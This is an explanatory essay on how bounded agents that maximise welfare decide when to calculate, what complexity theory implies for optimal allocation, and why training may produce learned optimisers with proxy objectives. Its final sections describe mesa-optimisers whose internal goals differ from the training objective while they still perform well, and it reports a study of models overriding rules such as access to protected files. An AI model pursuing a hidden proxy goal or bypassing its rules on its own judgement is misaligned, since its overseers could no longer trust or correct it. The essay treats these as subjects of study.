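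Rule consequentialists reply that teaching complicated rules uses up some of the good those rules would do. In the encyclopedia's example, Code B would do 5 units more good than Code A once people had accepted it, but teaching it would use up 7 units and teaching Code A only 1, so Code A is better by 1 unit. Endless exceptions would also weaken trust. Extreme cases fall under Hooker's rule about preventing disasters, though according to the encyclopedia the theory may need to be clearer about what counts as a disaster, especially when the alternative is to harm an innocent person.

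If rule-consequentialism does not collapse into act-consequentialism, it again faces the charge of incoherence, which Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, calls a major objection to the theory. An agent whose job is to maximise aggregate welfare cannot use Hooker's reply to that charge, so it needs a different answer.

### The value of thinking first

Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, take act consequentialism as their criterion of rightness and ask how a bounded agent should decide what to do. They recommend *maxims*, principles that pick out the right act in many situations but that an agent should sometimes override. For example, chess players generally try to control the centre, but a player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves will give up the centre to get it.

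Their model starts with an agent that can follow a maxim and get 0. Overriding the maxim would yield either $+2N$ or $-2N$, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which by thinking. If it thinks, it will override only when the result is good, so the value of computation is

$$\tfrac12 \max(0,\,2N) + \tfrac12 \max(0,\,-2N) = N.$$

This value is never negative, because the agent can still follow the maxim after thinking. Thinking is worthwhile if $N$ exceeds the value of the resources it uses. Suppose those resources are worth 3. If $N = 10$, thinking gains 7 on balance, so the agent should think and then choose the option that comes out best. If $N = 1$, thinking loses 2, so the agent should follow the maxim straight away.

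Agrawal and Danks extend the model to agents that can become more confident by thinking longer. Suppose a quick look lowers the net gain by 1 and gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. A verdict that is right with probability $q$ is worth $N(2q-1)$, or $0.6N$ here. The net gains are as follows.

| Stakes ($N$) | Follow the maxim | Quick look (80% reliable, cost 1) | Full analysis (certain, cost 3) |
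|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Even odds make thinking look more attractive than it usually is, because a maxim worth having is right most of the time. Suppose that overriding it would gain $G$ in one case in a hundred and do serious harm in the rest. Thinking then gains only $G/100$ on average, and if thinking itself loses 3, it is worthwhile only when $G$ is more than 300. In general, the possible gain has to exceed the loss from thinking divided by the probability that the maxim is wrong. The rule about preventing disasters need not be stipulated separately because, as Agrawal and Danks point out, it follows from the decision about whether to think. The model also shows how large a disaster has to be for thinking to be worthwhile.

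In their moral example, a friend asks where his weapon is, and you know but would rather he didn't have it. Ordinarily, whether to reconsider the rule against lying is a close call. If the friend has become ill and you believe he will hurt someone, the possible gain from reconsidering far outweighs the effort of a moment's thought.

The model excludes rule worship. An agent that already knows that breaking the maxim would do more good has nothing left to calculate, so it breaks the maxim. This will not satisfy everyone who finds rules attractive. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would bring one person 1,000 units of good if kept, and another act that would bring someone else 1,001. He thought it far from obvious that we should break the promise for one extra unit. Agrawal and Danks can explain why an agent would not normally check for so small a gain, but if the agent already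 knows the figures, their model implies, as Smart's view does, that it should break the promise.

The agent's maxims need not collapse into case-by-case calculation, because it doesn't have to refine them until they cover every case. It can keep coarse maxims and work out details only when a lot is at stake, so in everyday decisions it behaves quite differently from an agent that calculates every time. Agrawal and Danks assumed act consequentialism from the start, so their account of what makes acts right could not collapse into it. Their theory is a successor to Hare's two levels of moral thinking, with a definite criterion for when to move from one level to the other.

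### Looking for disasters first

Thinking about a decision often means imagining what might happen, and an agent in a hurry can imagine only a few outcomes. Which ones it should choose is the subject of a paper by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Their example is Russian roulette. Playing brings a thrill worth 1 with probability 5/6, and death, worth $-10^9$, with probability 1/6. An agent that imagines each outcome as often as it would really occur, and averages the results, will refuse to play only if death comes up at least once. The chance of that in $n$ samples is

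$$1 - (5/6)^n.$$

With ten samples, the agent has an 83.85 percent chance of noticing the disaster, and it needs 51 samples to raise that chance to 99.99 percent. Rarer disasters require many more samples. If the chance of losing $10^9$ units is one in a million, the agent needs almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of noticing it, although the expected loss is about 1,000 units.

Lieder and colleagues propose that the agent should sample outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their utility:

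$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)|.$$

In Russian roulette, death then has a weight of $10^9/6$ and the thrill a weight of $5/6$, so the agent's first sample is almost certain to be death. The agent is supposed to correct for this bias when it averages its samples, but it can't do that with only one. It estimates the value of playing at $-10^9$, about six times worse than the true expected value, but that one sample is enough for it to decide correctly not to play.

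In theory, the best weighting uses each outcome's distance from the gamble's expected value, which is the number the agent is trying to find. Lieder and colleagues replace the expected value with the average result of similar past decisions or, if the agent has nothing to go on, with zero. The figure of one sample depends on this replacement. Agrawal and Danks quote that figure beside the theoretical formula, but under that formula an agent facing a gamble with two outcomes would sample each half the time, and would need about 14 samples to be 99.99 percent sure of sampling death at least once.

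Agrawal and Danks use the argument to defend strong moral aversions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a case of consensual incest between adults that was stipulated to cause no harm. People condemned it but struggled to explain why. Agrawal and Danks compare incest in general to Russian roulette because both offer a likely but small gain and a small chance of something terrible, so a strong aversion is reasonable. Haidt's case lacks this danger, but people would gain so little by reconsidering their aversion that they do better to keep it.

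An aversion of this kind is a proxy for expected welfare. It replaces the single weighted sample without requiring the agent to imagine anything, and it works well if the disaster is real and refusing does little harm. But it is less flexible than sampling. For example, a medicine might save one patient in ten and kill one in 10,000. If a life saved counts as much as a life lost, weighted sampling will produce a rescue a thousand times as often as a death, and the agent will rightly prescribe the medicine, whereas an agent with a fixed aversion to killing patients might refuse.

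People seem to give extreme events extra weight. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in the past year, and found that the more extreme participants considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159. But the extra weight may not be enough when people learn the odds from experience. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that they still choose as though rare events happened less often than they do, though the effect is weaker when the rare event is also extreme. One person's experience is therefore a poor source of aversions to very rare disasters, which is a reason to adopt some of these aversions from other people.

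### The cost of deciding whether to think

To test whether $N$ exceeds the cost, the agent has to estimate $N$. That estimate also takes thought, so the regress that Bales discussed returns.

Agrawal and Danks reply that agents only approximate the comparison. They cite evidence that people already adjust their thinking to the circumstances, including research on how long chess players spend on their moves. They leave open whether people calculate the value of thinking or use heuristics for it, and whether such heuristics would come from individual development or evolution.

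Another possible source is trial and error. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,328 people faced a series of dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice before facing the next dilemma. In the first experiment, one group always got good outcomes from the cost–benefit option, and the share choosing it rose from 51.8 percent on the first dilemma to 68.2 percent on the last. The other group always got good outcomes from following the rule, and the share choosing the cost–benefit option fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent.

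One of their models shows how this kind of learning could stop the regress. The agent stores a value $Q_m$ for each method $m$ of deciding, and after each decision it updates the value of the method it used:

$$Q_m \leftarrow Q_m + \alpha\,(r - Q_m),$$

where $r$ is the agent's own judgement of how right the decision was, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns. The agent then tends to use the method with the higher value. Comparing two stored numbers takes hardly any thought, so it need not ask whether the comparison is worthwhile. The price is that the agent learns only from results it can see. Participants got clear feedback at once, and in each group the same method always worked. Effects that are decades away give no such feedback.

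### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian think it is a mistake to optimise the thinking behind each decision separately. They call this aim metalevel rationality, and they point out that finding the ideal amount and kind of thinking is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality applies the test to the agent's program instead. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the value that results when it runs program $l$ in environment $E$, the best program is

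$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Any time that the program spends thinking, including thinking about whether to think, reduces $V$ if the delay does harm.

Suppose an agent will face 100 decisions, ten with $N = 10$ and ninety with $N = 1$, and that each full analysis subtracts 3 from its score. A program that always follows the maxim scores 0. One that always runs the analysis gains 7 on each of the ten important decisions and loses 2 on each of the others, for a total of −110. A third program first checks the stakes, which subtracts 0.1 per decision, and runs the analysis only when they are high. It scores 60. If each check subtracted more than 0.7, the program that always follows the maxim would score highest, because checking all 100 decisions would subtract more than the 70 points gained by analyzing the ten important ones.

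Under bounded optimality, the agent no longer faces a regress, because its program determines when it thinks. But a designer, evolution or a training process still has to find a good program, and that search may be much harder than any decision the agent will face.

Russell and Subramanian compare their proposal to philosophy's shift from judging individual acts to judging general policies, though they say philosophers made that shift because individual and social rationality conflict, not because the right act is hard to compute. The comparison suggests that something like rule worship could return. People may rely on a promise only because the agent's program keeps promises without recalculating. If that trust is valuable enough, the best program might keep a promise even when it has calculated that breaking it would do slightly more good.

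In game theory, limits on players' computation can help them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If they play a fixed number of rounds, players without computational limits will betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players can sustain nearly full cooperation if each is a simple machine with few enough internal states. Both do better because neither can carry out the full calculation.

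The best program need not contain any maxims that a person would recognise. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett's example was a university department's procedure for admitting PhD students.

### Agreement in place of a sum

The same reasoning about costs can serve a different goal. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should approximate what the people affected by a decision would agree to in an ideal negotiation. A real negotiation comes closest to this but costs the most. Cheaper methods include simulating a negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, and applying a rule that came out of an earlier agreement. The agent should choose the method $m$ with the highest value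 of

$$E\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain compared with having no agreement, and $C$ is the cost of the method.

Maximizing the product of the gains can give a very different result from maximizing their sum. Suppose the households with incomes of 1,000 and 10,000 can split the grant of 1,000, but get nothing if they fail to agree. Maximizing the sum gives the whole grant to the poorer household, for a total gain of 0.69. Maximizing the product gives about 460 to the poorer household and 540 to the richer one, for a total gain of 0.43. The product is small whenever either gain is small, and the richer household needs a lot of money to gain much.

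Levine and colleagues offer the product as only one way to formalise an ideal agreement. They accept that simple aggregate benefit is another candidate, and that a utilitarian could use the same approach to approximate a different target. They prefer agreement because it prevents one party from imposing its values on everyone else.

Agreement can also be useful to an agent that cares only about aggregate welfare, because an arrangement raises aggregate welfare if everyone affected correctly expects to gain from it. In one of the paper's examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but on New Year's Eve all the affected neighbours are invited to a party and consent to it. An agent that understood the purpose of the ban would allow an exception. As a proxy for aggregate welfare, though, agreement misses every arrangement that does a great deal of good but leaves someone worse off, and people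 not yet born cannot take part in the negotiation.

Levine and colleagues tested the choice between methods on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the hard cases, a common rule blocked a result that everyone involved would accept. For example, an agent might need a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. Models told to apply rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first, based on the stakes and how unusual the situation was, were highly accurate on the easy cases with less text and switched to simulated negotiation more often on the hard ones.

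The researchers wrote the cases and defined the right answer as the one an ideal negotiation would reach, so the high score for simulating a negotiation is unsurprising. The experiment supports the claim that a model can adjust its effort to a case more strongly than the claim that agreement is the right goal.

### What the agent must already know

An agent needs a lot of information to use any of these methods. In Agrawal and Danks's example, the agent knows how much it could gain or lose and how likely each result is, and lacks only the answer for the present case. Agrawal and Danks focus on limits to computation and leave limits to knowledge for future work. An agent that samples outcomes cannot sample a disaster it has never thought of. A program that is best in one environment may do badly in another. An agent that simulates a negotiation needs to know what everyone wants.

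The agent also needs sound maxims, or at least a fair idea of how often they fail. If it thinks a maxim fails once in 10,000 cases when it fails once in ten, it will underestimate the value of thinking by a factor of a thousand. An allocator that has only seen thatched roofs on poor people's houses will make this mistake in a district of thatched holiday cottages. It will see no reason to check its roof rule there, so it will not discover the error. Checking one decision in a hundred at random, at a cost of 3 per check, would cost an average of 0.03 per decision and would eventually reveal that the rule fails there.

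## What complexity theory proves about finding the best outcome for everyone

The models of when to calculate assume that a full analysis takes a fixed amount of work, such as 3 units, but in practice the amount depends on the size of the problem. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems it grows so fast that no computer could finish the calculation for large versions.

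### Choosing among thirty programmes

Suppose an allocator can run any combination of 30 welfare programmes whose effects interact, so that each combination has its own value. For example, a clinic does more good if there is a road to it, and two training schemes may compete for the same trainees. There are $2^{30}-1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ non-empty combinations, and evaluating them all at one a second would take about 34 years. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses the same numbers for a person choosing among 30 ingredients at a salad bar.

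Each extra programme doubles the work, so a machine twice as fast can handle only one more programme in the same time. At a billion combinations a second, checking them all takes about a second for 30 programmes, 13 days for 50 and nearly 37 years for 60.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it has such an algorithm. Checking every combination takes $2^n - 1$ steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$.

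If the interactions can take any form and the allocator can learn a combination's value only by evaluating it, the allocator must evaluate every combination to be sure of finding the best. Even when only one is left, that one could be the best.

Often, though, the allocator has a compact description of how programmes interact and can reason from that. Suppose each programme does one unit of good, but some pairs clash because they need the same building, and the allocator has a list of the clashes. It then needs the largest set of programmes with no clash. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every question in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof we can check in polynomial time. "Is there a set of 12 programmes without a clash?" is in NP because anyone shown such a set can check it quickly.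 Confirming that 12 is the maximum seems harder still, since it means showing that every set of 13 contains a clash, so an allocator given the best plan might be unable to tell that it is the best.

Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, a conjecture called P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems, and Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of them brought this one closer to being settled. The next month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP itself at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

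A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. OpenAI announced the disproof on October 26, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Many older texts are therefore wrong to describe NP-hard problems as needing exponential time. These problems may need more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time.

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can solve every case of it, however long it runs. Alan Turing's example was determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Choosing the best combination of 30 programmes once is decidable, since the allocator could in principle check all of the roughly one billion combinations. But if the allocator must manage the programmes forever, with only partial information about their effects, finding the best policy is undecidable in general.

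### Where the difficulty comes from

Stenseke surveys the computational problems that moral theories pose. He starts with a consequentialist agent that can ask an oracle how much good any act would do. Picking the best of $n$ separate acts then takes about $n$ steps. A large number of affected people is also manageable. By Stenseke's count, checking two actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion computations, which a machine doing a billion a second would finish in 80 seconds.

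Plans of at most two acts are also manageable, since 30 acts yield only 465 of them. The number of plans becomes a problem when a plan can contain any number of acts. If order also matters, four acts yield 64 plans instead of 15, and 30 acts yield about $7 \times 10^{32}$.

Real agents have no oracle, so they must predict what their acts will cause. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with a probability for each influence. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are working at a train station, staffing affects their stress, and both affect whether a trolley runs away. If 30 yes-or-no events form a simple chain, calculating the last one's probability takes about 120 steps. If the events can influence each other in arbitrary patterns, finding or even approximating the probability is NP-hard.

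Agents also have to act on incomplete information in a changing world. Stenseke describes a kindergarten manager with fewer babysitters than children. An unwatched child may get into mischief, and the manager's information about that child goes out of date. In the general version of this problem, called the restless bandit, even determining whether the best achievable reward is above zero is hard. An algorithm that always got at least, say, half of the best reward would answer that question, so approximation is just as hard.

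Other agents make planning harder, because each may be predicting what the others will do. An agent that considers four models of another agent, and reasons four levels deep about what each thinks the other thinks, has to solve 256 planning problems, each hard by itself.

| Source of difficulty | What the agent must find | Result | Assumption needed to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
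| Combinations of acts | Best subset, when only evaluating a subset reveals its value | $2^n-1$ evaluations | None |
| Causal inference | Probability of an event in an arbitrary Bayesian network | NP-hard, even to approximate | P ≠ NP |
| Partial observation | Best policy for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Partial observation without a time limit | Best policy for an endless future | Undecidable | None |
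| A world that changes unobserved | Best way to divide attention | PSPACE-hard, even to approximate | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Other agents | Best joint policy for agents with different information | NEXP-hard | None |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies it. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

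The result about an endless future depends on the agent caring about all of it. If an agent counts each year's welfare 5 percent less than the previous year's, everything after the first century has only about 0.6 percent of the total weight, so the agent can plan for a hundred years and ignore the rest. But a simple sum of welfare counts a life equally whenever it occurs, so an agent that discounts only to make planning possible is using a proxy.

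Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that consequentialism may work better as a theoretical ideal than as a way of making decisions. He also advances a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which applies complexity theory to human morality. The idea is that if people's moral thinking must be tractable, complexity results limit which problems we can reasonably expect followers of a moral theory to solve. This limit applies to decision procedures rather than to criteria of rightness.

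An agent that follows rules can look up its response to a situation in almost no time. Stenseke points out that this works only if the agent classifies the situation correctly and the stored response is right in every situation of that kind. Somebody has to acquire that knowledge beforehand. A proxy likewise reduces the computation each decision takes, but it will be poor unless someone has already done the hard work of finding a good one.

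### Problems that are easier

If the programmes do not interact, the welfare from a combination is the sum of their separate values. Without a budget, the allocator should simply run every programme that does good. If programme $i$ does $v_i$ units of good and costs $c_i$, and the budget is $B$, the allocator must choose the set $S$ that solves

$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S} v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B.$$

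Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, but the allocator can get within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in polynomial time, by rounding:

1. Discard every programme that costs more than the whole budget. Let $v_{\max}$ be the largest value that remains.
2. Round each value down to a multiple of $K = \varepsilon v_{\max}/n$. This loses less than $K$ per programme, so at most $\varepsilon v_{\max}$ altogether. The best combination is worth at least $v_{\max}$, so the loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.
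3. Every rounded value is now a whole number of units of size $K$, and no combination totals more than $n^2/\varepsilon$ units. Going through the programmes one by one, record the cheapest way of reaching each possible total.
4. Choose the highest total that the budget can cover.

This takes about $n^3/\varepsilon$ steps. With 30 programmes and a permitted loss of 1 percent, that is 2.7 million steps. Doubling the number of programmes to 60 raises it to about 22 million, while the number of combinations grows by a factor of about a billion.

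Another manageable case is that of benefits that diminish as they combine. Suppose the allocator has $m$ items to divide among $n$ people, and $v_j(S)$ is the benefit to person $j$ of receiving the set $S$. Benefits diminish if an extra item $x$ never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$v_j(S \cup \{x\}) - v_j(S) \ge v_j(T \cup \{x\}) - v_j(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

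Functions with this property are called submodular. Researchers have mostly studied the problem as a type of auction that aims to maximise the total value to the bidders. Auctions measure value in money, and a rich bidder may offer more only because money matters less to them. But the theorems below also hold for welfare if it satisfies the same conditions.

Finding the best division of items among people is NP-hard. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan prove that a greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible total. The allocator takes the items one at a time and gives each to whoever would gain most from it, given what they already have. With 30 items and 10 people, this requires about 300 evaluations, though there are $10^{30}$ possible divisions.

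The guarantee holds because giving everyone their share of the best division, on top of their greedy share, would at most double the greedy total. Each extra item adds no more than the greedy method gained when it handed out that item, because the method chose the person who would gain most at that point, and gains only shrink afterwards. With both shares, everyone would have at least what the best division gives them, so the best total is at most twice the greedy total.

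The greedy method can achieve as little as half the greatest possible total benefit. Suppose there are two courses, each with one place. Ann would benefit equally from either course but gain nothing from taking both, while Bob would benefit only from the first. The allocator starts with the first course, where Ann and Bob would gain equally, and happens to choose Ann. Neither of them can then benefit from the second course. Giving Bob the first course and Ann the second would have doubled the total benefit.

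More elaborate algorithms guarantee a share of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, as *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) reports. They need only *value queries*, which are questions about how much a person would benefit from a given set of items.

### Limits on approximation

Some problems are hard even for an agent that accepts an approximate answer. To prove this, researchers translate a hard yes-or-no question into a welfare problem. Suppose the translation makes the best possible welfare 100 if the answer is "yes" and at most 63 if it is "no". An algorithm that always got more than 63 percent of the optimum would score above 63 exactly when the answer is "yes". It would therefore answer the original question, so it can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

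For diminishing benefits, an algorithm that uses value queries needs exponentially many of them to guarantee any fixed improvement over 63 percent of the best possible total benefit, according to *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011). This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (2011) shows that the same limit applies to some benefits with compact descriptions, if P ≠ NP.

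The guarantee is far weaker when items are useful only in combination. A stove, a pot and fuel may be worth a lot to a household together and nothing separately. If each person benefits only from one particular bundle, the allocator faces a problem called set packing. *Submodular Welfare Maximization* (2013) notes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can guarantee a share of the best possible total welfare meaningfully better than $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of items, even though each person's value for any bundle is trivial to work out. With 10,000 items, that share is 1 percent. A clinic that needs a road is one such case, so the prospects for the 30 programmes depend heavily on whether they mostly duplicate or mostly complement one another.

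People may also misreport how much they would benefit. In principle, a well-known auction design makes honesty each bidder's best policy and maximises welfare, but it requires finding the exact optimum. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms* cites Shahar Dobzinski's proof that designs that always make honesty the best policy and use a feasible number of value queries cannot guarantee much more than $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the optimum for $m$ items, even when extra items bring diminishing benefits. With 10,000 items, requiring that honesty always be the best policy lowers the best guarantee from 63 percent to about 1 percent.

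None of these limits depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, but many other results on approximation did. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming is now known to be NP-hard.

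One of those problems is Max Cut, which an allocator might face when dividing people between two shelters to separate as many hostile pairs as possible. The standard technique guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum possible separations. Limits like this used to depend on the conjecture, but now depend only on P ≠ NP.

### From worst cases to actual decisions

A proof that finding the best outcome is NP-hard shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds it in every case. This doesn't imply that no agent can pursue the best outcome. The proof doesn't show how common the hard cases are, whether a particular allocator will meet one, or whether typical cases are easy. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, so they cannot rely on worst-case hardness alone.

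Small problems may be easy whatever their complexity class, and large ones may break into small parts. Suppose the 30 programmes are split evenly among six regions and interact only within a region. The allocator can then choose the best combination for each region separately. That takes $6 \times 31 = 186$ evaluations, or about three minutes at one a second instead of 34 years. But the assumption that regions do not affect each other could be wrong. Stenseke makes the same point about Bayesian networks, where the restrictions that make inference tractable may not match the real pattern of causes. An allocator that ignores effects between regions to save time is using a simplified formula as a proxy.

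Stenseke mostly analyses exact solutions, because he takes consequentialism to require the best outcome and because any cut-off for a good enough approximation would need a justification. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. But a welfare maximiser does not need a cut-off. It can prefer 50 to 40 and 60 to 50, and run the best program its machine allows, in line with bounded optimality. Programs already play Go at a superhuman level without computing perfect play, although Stenseke rightly notes that Go has a simple board and a clear result. His results on causal inference and restless bandits are a more serious problem for the maximiser, because they rule out efficient general methods even for approximate answers.

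Approximation guarantees also have limits. They are stated as a share of some total, and that share depends on where we start counting. If people already have 1,000 units of welfare and the best plan would add 100, a plan that adds 50 achieves half of the possible gain but 95 percent of the possible total. The allocation theorems also assume that no item harms anyone. If the best plan does 1,000 units of good and 990 of harm, its net gain is 10, but a plan with the same harms and 95 percent of the benefits leaves people worse off by 40.

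More fundamentally, the guarantees assume that the agent can find out how much welfare a given choice would produce. Feldman's doctor could not do this for a single prescription. Rough estimates may be enough for the greedy method. If the allocator always picks someone whose gain is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest available gain, the argument for the guarantee still works, and the allocator achieves at least

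$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

of the best total. With $\alpha = 1/2$, that is a third. But this requires a limit on how badly the estimates can mislead the allocator, and complexity theory doesn't supply one.

If the allocator evaluates its choices by a proxy, any guarantee applies to the proxy. In the two-household example, an allocator that maximises registered income achieves 100 percent of its target but only 14 percent of the possible welfare gain.

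## Theoretical reasons why training selects proxies

A bounded agent has good reason to use a proxy, but that doesn't explain how a trained system could acquire one nobody chose. The usual account comes from "Risks from Learned Optimization", where Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a learned optimiser's internal objective may well be a proxy for its training objective. Others had already discussed such systems as "optimization daemons", but the paper gave the idea its present form. It mostly concerned systems more advanced than any that existed then, so it relied on arguments instead of examples. Researchers have since trained small agents that learn the wrong objective, and in 2026 several groups modelled how habits spread during training.

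### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

Training adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers $\theta$ that determine how it works. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimiser with two nested searches, one by the training process and one by the system itself:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta E[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi E[O_{\text{internal}}(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

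A system with parameters $\theta$ has an internal objective and adopts the behaviour $\pi_\theta$ that scores best on it. The training process then scores this behaviour on the training objective and keeps the parameters whose behaviour does best. The internal objective affects the training score only through behaviour, so two systems that behave identically in training get the same score, however much their objectives differ.

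Suppose every needy household in an allocator's training records has the same ten signs of poverty, such as a thatched roof, an earth floor and no electricity, and no other household has any of them. The allocator could look for any one of these signs or any combination of them, which gives 1,023 possible targets. On these records, all 1,023 lead to the same grants as aiming at welfare would.

Sometimes the training data show which objective earns the reward, but the training process can't use that information. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the system earns reward when the lamp lights up. The timing shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same.

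Hubinger and colleagues infer that when many objectives fit the data, most learned optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong one. Counting objectives isn't enough to establish this, because training doesn't pick among them at random. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the rewarded attempts become more likely. What the system learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try early. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that a reward can only evaluate the motivations a model tries out. An allocator that already tends to reason about people's welfare might therefore keep doing so, even though 1,023 other targets would have earned the same reward. The case for expecting a proxy is stronger if proxies also have some advantage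 over the real objective, and Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to think they do.

### Proxies as work done in advance

An agent that cares only about a distant goal has to work out how its options affect that goal every time it acts. Training can save it this work by giving it an objective made up of things that usually serve the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Humans care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain, all of which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If we cared only about spreading our genes, we would have to work out that eating and cooperating help us reproduce. A child would have no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it realised that the injury might very slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because children dislike pain, they avoid such injuries without making this inference. Early humans didn't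 have the information for such inferences, and the computation might have been beyond any brain.

The same trade-off arises for an agent that serves welfare. Suppose it has 100 options, whose welfare values are random numbers between 0 and 1. Working out an option's true value takes 20 steps, while checking a proxy takes one. If the agent chooses by the proxy, it gets the best of the options it examines 90 percent of the time and a random one of them otherwise.

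| | Aims at welfare | Aims at the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are free | examines all 100 options, scores 0.99 | examines all 100 options, scores 0.94 |
| At most 100 steps | examines 5 options, scores 0.83 | examines all 100 options, scores 0.94 |
| Each step lowers the score by 0.001 | examines 6 options, scores 0.74 | examines 29 options, scores 0.89 |

If computation were unlimited and unpenalised, training would favour an agent that aims at welfare. When designers limit or penalise computation, training favours an agent that aims at a proxy, even though the training objective measures welfare perfectly. The proxy is quicker to evaluate, so the agent can examine more options, and this improves its choices more than the proxy's small errors worsen them.

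Hubinger and colleagues therefore call a penalty on computation time a double-edged sword. It makes a learned optimiser less likely, because searching takes longer than following ready-made rules. But if training produces a learned optimiser anyway, the penalty makes a proxy more likely. The benefit of using a proxy also depends on a stable relationship between the proxy and the goal. A taste for sugar, for example, served people better when sweet food was harder to get. Training can prepare an optimiser only for circumstances like those in training.

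### Objectives that are easier to encode and to reach

Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and some proxies are simpler than the real objective. Pain, for example, is easy to encode because it is closely tied to what the body senses. Early humans could not have learned from their senses that genes exist, so a brain that aimed at spreading genes would have needed built-in knowledge of DNA and of how behaviour affects inheritance.

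This argument is weaker for a language model, which is trained on a lot of text about what makes lives go well. By the end of its initial training it probably has some concept of welfare, so an objective that uses this concept may take little extra encoding. The argument about computation is not weakened in the same way. Feldman's doctor knew what a good outcome for her patient was but couldn't work out which of 24,000 drugs would produce it.

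Hubinger and colleagues also argue that systems are likely to learn proxies first. Most training methods improve a system in small steps and keep a new component only if it improves the system as it stands. To pursue a proxy such as school attendance, an allocator has to predict how its grants affect attendance. To pursue welfare through attendance, it must also predict how attendance affects welfare. The second prediction is useless without the first, so we might expect the system to become good at raising attendance before it starts to aim at welfare. Whether it ever does aim at welfare depends on whether training includes cases where attendance and welfare do not rise together.

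### Four ways to do well with the wrong objective

The paper distinguishes four ways in which a system can perform well in training even though its internal objective differs from the training objective. It illustrates three of them with a robot meant to keep a floor clean. All four could also arise in an allocator trained to raise a district's aggregate welfare.

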